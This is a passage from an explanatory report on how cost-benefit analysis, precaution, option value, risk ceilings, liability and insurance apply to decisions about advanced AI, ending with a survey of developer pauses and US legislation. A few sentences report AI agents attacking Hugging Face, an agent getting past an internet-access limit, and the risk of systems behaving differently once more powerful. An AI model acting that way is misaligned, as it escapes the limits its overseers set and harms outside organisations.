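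Let wᵢ be the share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert catastrophe i if it could avert only that one, and let τᵢ be the share that averting it would actually cost. With γ above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert both into units of wellbeing:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−γ) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should then avert the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

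(1 + sum of the Bᵢ) / (product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

When society averts more than one catastrophe, the benefits add while the costs multiply. Suppose γ is 2, and society would give up 50% of consumption to avert a pandemic and 15% to avert an AI disaster. If averting each would cost 10% of consumption, each is worth averting on its own.

| Catastrophes averted | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| AI disaster only | 1.06 |
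| Pandemic only | 1.80 |
| Both | 1.76 |

Society should avert only the pandemic, because once people have paid for that, they would give up just 8% of consumption to avert the AI disaster, and averting it costs 10%. If averting the AI disaster cost 5%, society should avert both.

The interaction matters only for large sacrifices. Someone who wants to spend a tenth of GDP on AI safety should first ask what else society needs to protect itself against, but a programme that costs a few hundredths of 1% barely affects what people can afford. Martin and Pindyck's basic model covers catastrophes that destroy consumption but leave people alive, so it can't be applied directly to extinction. Some measures, such as better protection for power grids, work against several threats, and their benefits against all of them should be counted.

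### Rules that need fewer probabilities

Some philosophers and lawyers would replace expected value with a rule that requires less evidence. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it requires no probabilities. John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a New Yorker who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the flight might crash.

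Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Borrowing conditions from John Rawls, he would apply maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also required the threats to be realistic. People arguably have no reliable probabilities for extinction from AI, but it is doubtful that they care little about the gains, which might include cures for diseases that are killing them.

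Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) describes weaker and stronger versions of precaution against catastrophe. Under the mildest, officials should give catastrophic risks their full expected value, even when the risks are very unlikely and the public ignores them. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss. The strongest resembles maximin and applies when nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein insists that officials also count the cost of precaution and any new dangers it creates.

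Posner keeps cost-benefit analysis but uses a range of probabilities. Suppose a safety programme would lower the chance of extinction by between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points. If we count only American lives, at $10 million each, that reduction is worth between $33 billion and $3.3 trillion. The programme is clearly worthwhile if it costs less than $33 billion, and clearly not if it costs more than $3.3 trillion. Analysts must still use judgement between those limits, and the limits themselves depend on a guess about how much the programme would reduce the risk.

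### Catastrophe on both sides

These rules are easiest to apply when caution is safe. But slowing AI could leave people exposed to dangers that AI would have helped to prevent. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would halve the risk of extinction from AI, but raise the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic from 0.2% to 0.5% because AI-designed vaccines would arrive too late.

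| Extinction risk from AI if built now | Total risk, build now | Total risk, delay | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2%** | 0.4% | 0.6% | Build now |
| **0.6%** | 0.8% | 0.8% | Equal |
| **5%** | 5.2% | 3.0% | Delay |

Maximin does not favour either choice, because the worst outcome of both is extinction, and Sunstein's strongest version fails for the same reason. His mildest version and Posner's method both favour delay if the AI risk is above 0.6%, which is between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts in 2022. Weitzman's theorem does not help, because an analyst can't subtract one infinite loss from another.

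The break-even point in this comparison doesn't depend on the value of survival. It is 0.6% whether extinction costs $80 quadrillion or a million times as much, so a person who cares mainly about extinction can't justify caution just by pointing to the size of the loss. It would also be worth looking for a third option, such as developing AI tools for vaccine design while holding back the most general systems.

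### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Somebody might claim that a routine software update has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of ending humanity. With eight billion lives at stake, eliminating that risk would be worth $80. Counting enough future lives, as in the argument that Shulman and Thornley say overshoots, could raise that to trillions of dollars without any better evidence. Maximin doesn't help, because it would forbid the update however small the chance. Gardiner and Sunstein would probably dismiss the threat as unrealistic.

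One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a million, but this can miss small risks that add up. If a developer releases 10,000 updates, each with a 1-in-2-million chance of disaster, the total risk is about 0.5%, yet every update falls below the threshold. Applying the threshold to the whole series solves this, but then somebody has to decide which updates belong to the series. Capping the value of survival avoids the problem but gives future people less weight.

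Most estimates for AI are not that small. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is close to the yearly chance of a house fire that Leigh cites, and most homeowners insure against fire. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of building, within a decade, something humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Accepting this doesn't require appealing to infinite losses or distant generations. The comparison with Pascal would be fair if the true risk were one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no forecaster's record could rule that out, though such a record couldn't rule out 5% either.

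## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

Most of these methods treat a decision about AI as one that people make once, with the evidence they have. Often people can also wait and decide when they know more. Waiting has drawbacks, but it can be valuable when a step is irreversible.

### When a good project should still wait

Suppose a city could give every pupil an AI tutor. The tutor would be worth $10 million in its first year. After that, there is a 60% chance that pupils learn more, a gain of $100 million, and a 40% chance that they gradually lose the ability to work without help, a loss of $100 million. Once teachers have rebuilt their courses around the tutor, the city can't get rid of it.

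Adopting the tutor now is worth $10 million + $60 million − $40 million = $30 million on average, so a simple cost-benefit analysis would approve it. But suppose researchers elsewhere will find out within a year whether the tutor helps. A city that waits gives up the first $10 million and then adopts the tutor only if it helps, which is worth 60% of $100 million, or $60 million, on average. The city should wait, even though adopting now has a positive expected value.

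The advantage of waiting depends on both the research and the permanence of the tutor:

| | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| **No research** | +$30m | +$20m |
| **Research, and the tutor is permanent** | +$30m | +$60m |
| **Research, and the city can remove the tutor** | +$70m | +$60m |

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher worked out this effect for building on wild land. The OECD also credits the economist Claude Henry, who published on it the same year. *Option value* is what the chance to learn is worth to someone who waits. For the city it is $40 million, the difference between waiting with the research ($60 million) and waiting without it ($20 million).

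*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) shows that an analyst who ignores future research will be biased towards acting at once. Waiting is not always best, though. If the tutor's first-year benefits were above $40 million, the city should adopt it now and accept the risk.

### Two models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it was clear that chatbots harmed learning. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so society should adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage.

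In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and a coming disaster arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

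Surprisingly, a better technology should take longer to spread, because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness. Many of its benefits also lie so far in the future that relatively little is lost by waiting a few years. This holds only for large harms; if the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption.

The decades of delay also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under that assumption, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that the first industries should wait about 18 years in the slower-growth case and 9 in the faster one. If the new technology started more than 25% better, those industries should adopt it immediately.

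Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches different conclusions by changing the assumption about how people learn of harms. In his model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a technology brings a net gain of $100 million a year if it is safe and a net loss of $100 million a year if it is harmful, and a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that it is harmful. A year of full use has an expected loss of $20 million, but it shows whether the technology is harmful. If the regulator can withdraw a harmful technology after that year, the second year has an expected gain of $40 million, from the 40% chance that the technology is safe. This exceeds the first year's expected loss, so the regulator should allow the technology even though it is probably harmful.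 If researchers could find out whether it is harmful without anyone using it, the regulator should wait and get the expected $40 million gain without the first year's expected loss.

Gans compares the best rate of early adoption with the best rate if nobody could learn anything:

| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning from use** | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
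| **Learning from research** | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, no matter how few industries use the technology, and they leave the alternative, that learning depends on use, to future work. This assumption separates the two models. Fisher and Hanemann had already distinguished these two kinds of learning in 1985. Drilling may be the only way to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone building on the land.

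The value of a trial also depends on how much use it takes to reveal the harm. Suppose the city can discover the tutor's effects only by using it, and a trial in a tenth of its schools would reveal them. The trial is worth $57 million, even if those schools can't stop using a harmful tutor afterwards. But if a trial of that size has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm, as in Gans's model, it is worth less than $25 million, and adopting the tutor everywhere would be better. The best choice would then be to start in five out of eight schools, which is worth about $36 million. A small trial is therefore a good compromise only for harms that show up in small groups.

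### Which harms people can find before release

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits dangerous hacking ability fairly well, because developers can measure that ability before they release a model. The 2026 tests showed that such research can harm outsiders, but they also revealed problems before the public encountered them.

Gans thinks research works best where a product behaves in the laboratory much as it does in ordinary use, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It is less reliable where people change their behaviour in response to the product. An experiment might show that chatbots make pupils less motivated, but not how schools would change their teaching and exams over ten years. Fewer junior jobs, lost skills and distrust of genuine recordings are also hard to study until AI is widely used.

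Learning from use helps only if the harm appears before use has spread too far. In Gans's model, the regulator gets an answer after one period. With asbestos, the answer took decades, and faster adoption in 1900 would have exposed many more people without producing the evidence on mesothelioma much sooner. Slow effects of AI on people's skills could pose the same problem, because neither a short experiment nor a few years of use would reveal them.

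Loss of control over advanced AI fits neither model well. Researchers can test how agents behave, but a system might behave differently once it had more power. Learning from use doesn't help if the first failure is permanent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

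Gans gives a more recent example in Project Syndicate. Many people now worry that social media harms children's mental health, but the platforms are so widespread that no simple rule would solve the problem. He still calls the choice between accepting and rejecting AI a false dilemma, because governments can look for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. In the AI tutor example, adopting a removable tutor now is worth $70 million and waiting is worth $60 million, so the city could justify spending up to $10 million on old textbooks and staff training that would let it remove the tutor later.

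Gans also argues that governments should support AI designs that the market neglects, because by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactors and the industry then kept using designs that may not have been the safest or most efficient.

### The lives that delay could cost

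The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that doing without advanced AI is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought treatments that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises average life expectancy when

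(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% limit on acceptable risk depends on extreme assumptions. It would fall to 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, or to about 44% if future years of life were discounted at 3% a year.

The calculation also assumes that people must launch superintelligence now or never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, they should wait as long as another year saves more lives than it costs. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, without discounting:

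| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| **10%** | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The eight-month wait in the second row shows how the model works. Each year of waiting, 2.5% of people die. Four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so a year's delay loses about 2% of the population. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The loss and the gain are nearly equal at the start, so waiting soon stops being worthwhile.

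But 2.5% is about three times the real death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's eight billion. Bostrom's model has a higher rate because it assumes people face the same risk of death at every age, whereas most people alive today will not die for decades. With the real death rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. Delay would do even less harm if new treatments took years to test and distribute.

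Bostrom often favours building the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to be most productive when researchers can study the finished system. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), put the argument more bluntly in its headline, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

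Readers' main objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He replied in the LessWrong discussion that he would not argue that this is the correct view. The choice is crucial because most people alive today would not live through a 50-year delay, while future generations could still benefit from the delay. One possible defense of his approach is that governments usually give future people very little weight.

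Waiting would also be safer if ordinary medicine made progress against ageing. If it reduced age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom calculates, people would lose no more from a 50-year delay than they would from a delay of under ten years at today's death rates. He does not estimate how likely this is. People also differ in how long they can wait. Someone with a terminal illness has good reason to want superintelligence soon, while a healthy 20-year-old has more to lose from a hurried launch.

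### Rivals and dangerous periods

Waiting keeps an option open only if nobody else takes the step in the meantime. If one developer withholds a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one a month later, the delay achieves very little. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk from advanced AI depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology.

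A leading company can therefore delay for only a limited time before a rival catches up, and much depends on how it uses that time. Gan (2026) models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the most dangerous stage of development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader has 30 months for this stage. To keep the risk near 1% a month, safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to it.

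Keeping both promises is therefore possible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least about a fifth above that minimum. At that level, the plan lowers the risk of catastrophe to 8%. These figures are judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. But the model shows why a pause in which the company only serves customers would be a poor use of its lead, because it would not make the next system safer.

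Delay can also prolong existing dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that economic models often treat stagnation as perfectly safe, although some risky technologies already exist. Faster growth can reduce total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer, so that they are willing to give up more for safety.

The argument depends on the difference between *state risk*, which builds up for as long as people live with a dangerous technology, and *transition risk*, which comes from developing a new one. Suppose nuclear weapons and engineered viruses carry a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction for 40 years, until better defences remove it, and developing those defences carries a one-time risk of 10%. The total risk is about 26%. If society moves twice as fast and the one-time risk stays at 10%, the dangerous period lasts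 20 years and the total falls to about 19%. But if haste raises the one-time risk above about 19%, moving faster increases the total risk.

2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) quotes a concession that faster experiments can raise transition risk. The safest speed may then be limited, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) say that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds to the danger.

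AI could well be such an exception, because it might be the main source of the transition risk. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post on an earlier version, suggests that the argument probably fails if the risk from AI peaks high enough. It adds that society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety without slowing growth. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad is not convinced that growing wealth would reduce the risk as the earlier version predicted. The argument for speed is therefore stronger for technology in general than for the most advanced AI systems.

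### When a pause becomes permanent

Stopping can be hard to reverse too. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, and that enforcing it might require powers that governments would then keep. If researchers kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, AI could also advance dangerously fast afterward. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, such as when a company buys equipment with only one use.

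This possibility can change the decision about the AI tutor. Waiting is worth $60 million if the city acts on the research, but nothing if officials permanently ban the tutor regardless of the results. With a 20% chance of such a ban, waiting is worth $48 million, still more than the $30 million from adopting now. If the chance is above 50%, the city should adopt the tutor immediately.

A later government could lift a ban on AI, but nobody could reverse extinction. For humanity as a whole, that is a strong reason to treat extinction as the more serious mistake. But people who die during the ban can't benefit when it ends, so for them both mistakes are permanent.

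Cost-benefit analysis can account for irreversible steps and the value of waiting if analysts include the choices people will have later. Fisher and Hanemann treat option value as part of a properly done calculation, not as an extra benefit to add afterwards. Analysts leave it out when they replace uncertain outcomes with averages and assume that nobody can change course.

Bostrom makes a similar calculation for superintelligence. In one version of his model, developers test the system each time safety research has reduced its risk by another 20%. They do best by launching sooner if the system passes and continuing to work on it if it fails. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing is also useful only if developers will act on a bad result. Likewise, if the city would adopt the tutor whatever the researchers found,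 waiting for their results would be worth $20 million, $10 million less than adopting it now.

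## What each view asks of governments and developers

Governments have to decide what to do about dangerous models while researchers are still studying the danger. In May 2026, Thompson and his critics disagreed about how far governments should go. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say Thompson's case for "extraordinary" rules rests on AI's unforeseen abilities.

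### Extraordinary action or resilience

Thompson does not define extraordinary action, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose three marks of it:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before the harm has happened, and often when a milder remedy exists.
2. It restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
3. Officials impose it by emergency declaration or executive order, without the usual lawmaking.

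The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI abilities out of circulation for long. The main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals catch up within months, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Governments that tried would therefore have to license new releases and restrict *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run. The next powerful technology would lead to calls for the same controls, and governments' new powers could become permanent.

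In the 1990s, American officials restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can restrict a useful technology for too long, but they could still be right to restrict a far more dangerous one. The same essay accepts that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable, despite their enormous cost.

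The second mark also fits misuse better than loss of control. No criminal directed OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. A rule on how OpenAI tests its agents would restrict the company responsible, so by this definition it would be less extraordinary than a ban on selling a tool that others might misuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead want governments to pay for resilience, for instance by using AI to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit this is politically difficult. Congress has to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can give orders to a few AI companies.

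### One dangerous model under both approaches

Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software of 10,000 hospitals, schools and small utilities. Each unprotected organisation has a 1% chance per month of an attack that costs $10 million, so the expected damage starts at $1 billion a month. Security teams can protect 1,000 organisations a month, or 2,000 with government money. Whatever the government does, an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months.

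| | 1,000 protected a month | 2,000 protected a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Release at once** | $5.0bn | $2.5bn |
| **Hold for four months while defenders use the model** | $1.8bn | $0.1bn |
| **Hold for four months while nobody prepares** | $5.0bn, but later | $2.5bn, but later |

Holding the model back helps only if defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept short delays of this kind and consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI can do.

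The hold also has a cost, because the public has to wait for the model's benefits. Without government money, the hold prevents $3.2 billion in damage, so it is worthwhile if those benefits are below $800 million a month. With the money, it prevents $2.4 billion, and the limit falls to $600 million a month.

The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after the fourth month. A government that still wants to keep the ability from criminals must then restrict the open-weight model too. Restricting it would make little sense here, since most organisations could be safe within a few more months, but would make more sense if the model helped people build a biological weapon and defences against the weapon were ten years away.

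### Setting a ceiling on risk

Regulators of other dangerous industries often limit the risk before they consider the benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Between those levels, companies must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. An English court explained in 1949 that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would reject a safeguard that costs $20 million and prevents $10 million in expected harm, but an inspector who expected companies to spend up to three times the benefit would require it.

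British nuclear inspectors have a separate target for accidents that would kill at least 100 people. The yearly chance of such an accident at any one site should be no more than 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

Aviation regulators require that any system failure that would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which they put at about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from the historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators divided that rate among about 100 possible failures to get one in a billion for each.

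Such a ceiling on AI risk would rule out trading risk for benefits above the limit and allow a modified cost-benefit analysis below it. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a limit of 0.001% existential risk per century, or 1 in 10 million a year, the same as the stricter nuclear target.

Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction risk from AI is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Only the superforecasters' figure is within the British limit for individual risk. Both exceed the nuclear target for accidents with 100 deaths, though that target applies to one site and the AI estimates cover the whole industry.

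Nobody can yet show that an AI system meets such a limit, because AI has no record like the one aviation regulators used. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore suggested in a 2024 paper that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability limits, which testers can measure more easily. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

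The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models asks developers to decide in advance which risks are acceptable. Companies choose how much risk to accept, so the code is less strict than the British limits.

### Why liability fails for the largest disasters

Liability law works reasonably well for harms to identifiable people. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over her son's suicide, which she blamed on chatbots. Loughran and Jones, in *Artificial intelligence on trial*, report that the court let the case proceed on the basis that the chatbot was a product, and allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of one of its components. They add that if AI is a normal technology, insurers already know how to handle such products.

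But a company can't pay more than it owns. In the invented case of a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, the damage would be $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion could pay at most 1% of the damage, so its expected liability is only $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would save society an expected $1 billion, but the developer would lose money by installing it.

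Compulsory insurance could help if insurers were willing to sell enough of it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) puts OpenAI's coverage at a reported $300 million. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money because they can't buy enough insurance.

### Insurers' exclusions

Many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurers asked to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but they limit coverage to between $25 million and $50 million per customer.

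Insurers mainly lack information. They don't know how often AI will cause losses or how large the losses could be, and they can't easily check which models customers use or how well customers control them. One faulty model could also produce thousands of claims at once. That is a problem for insurers even if every claim is for something as ordinary as bad financial advice, so the exclusions are not evidence that AI could cause extinction.

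The exclusions may also restrict the wrong activities. A clinic that can't insure an AI scheduling tool may give it up, while a well-funded developer can train a dangerous model without insurance.

Better incident reporting would give insurers some of the data they need. Lawfare traces the growth of cyber insurance partly to laws that made companies tell people when their data was stolen, which led to lawsuits and then to demand for insurance. But CSIS says that market took about 20 years to mature. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, similar to the one for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers and the industry pay first.

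Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters directly and charge developers a premium based on their risk. In the invented case, if the developer ran the same risk every year, its premium could be $1 billion a year, so it would be willing to pay $50 million for the safeguard. Investors could also share the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose value after a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers with weaker safety practices pay higher interest on these bonds.

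None of these schemes could compensate anyone after extinction, and Trout notes that governments couldn't either. Charging developers a premium in advance could still discourage them from taking the risk, but the premium would be a tax, and officials would have to set it without a market price.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the United States ask insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government and private insurers share the cost of terrorism. Since 2016, the Treasury has sent insurers detailed questions about a hypothetical attack, and since 2017 all but the smallest have had to answer.

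In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a cloud computing provider. The Treasury gives the exact location of the crash and asks each insurer to estimate its losses, including property damage and disability claims. Insurers then calculate how much they and the government would each pay. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced total losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

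An AI version could describe a failed cloud service or an attack on hospitals in enough detail for insurers to price it. Carpenter and colleagues expect insurers' discipline to reduce exaggerated fears and reveal neglected dangers.

The exercise estimates how much an attack would cost but not how likely one is. An official can still use the loss estimate to work out how likely an attack must be for a safeguard to break even. For example, a safeguard that costs $24 million a year and would prevent a $240 billion disaster is worthwhile if the yearly chance of that disaster is above 1 in 10,000.

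Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could spread much further than most terrorist attacks. The method would cost a few million dollars a year and would be worth trying for disasters that leave insurers in business, but it is less suited to a permanent loss of control.

### What the developers have done

AI companies began publishing their own safety thresholds in 2023. A company can usually change such rules when they become expensive. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking, and during development for one with "Critical" capability. Anthropic promised in its policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the promise.

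OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Press Trust of India reported that in September the company paused training, testing and other tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent got past a limit on internet access. These pauses resemble a carmaker halting production after a fault, and people who consider AI a normal technology could easily support them.

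Anthropic's delay was more precautionary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident forced the company to postpone the first stage of training its next model. It did so for at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, but smaller experiments continued.

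In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice, and they should ask how to build it as well as whether to. He therefore still weighs benefits against risks, and he calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". But he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

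TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and objects that Anthropic encourages a race to superintelligence by taking part in it. A six-week delay is far too short if he is right. If Amodei is right, the delay helps only as much as the work done in those weeks lowers the risk, and outsiders can't yet measure how much it does.

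### Self-interest

Companies that ask for caution may also profit from it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when training was due to start and when it will start. In October, before its shares went on sale, the company had already told investors about a delay, and it kept releasing products. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's November essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

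Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, objects to Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law so that AI companies can agree to slow down. She argues that officials should enforce existing laws and require tests of advanced systems. An agreement to slow down could reduce competition as well as danger. Asbestos cartels, for example, once held back safer substitutes.

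Khan's description of Amodei's plan as letting companies police themselves is only partly fair. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing. His November plan would let officials block unsafe models and would place independent evaluators inside companies, where they could check claims such as the six-week delay. A company's profits are a reason to verify its claims, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

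### The accord, the laws and the bills

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that President Trump and leading technology executives signed in September. The accord relies mostly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. The White House later told developers to hire external auditors by 31 December. Gabriel Weil warns that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would require liability insurance so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

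The same administration has also used much stronger powers. CSIS reports that it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These restrictions have all three marks of extraordinary action, even though Trump publicly favours self-regulation.

The binding state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, which fits the normal-technology view. Tam's *United States* explains that since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan, who hold the normal-technology view, support both transparency and audits.

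Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state laws. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

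| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for a model's unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to treating advanced AI as a distinct kind of risk, because it would cover models before companies use them internally and could prevent fully automated AI research. A rule that applied only at public release would have done nothing about the July attack. But most of the Act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of AI progress.

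Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject the trade-off. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and Casar says AI too powerful for humans to control must be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban would not affect today's chatbots, but lawmakers would have to define superintelligence clearly enough for developers to know when to stop.

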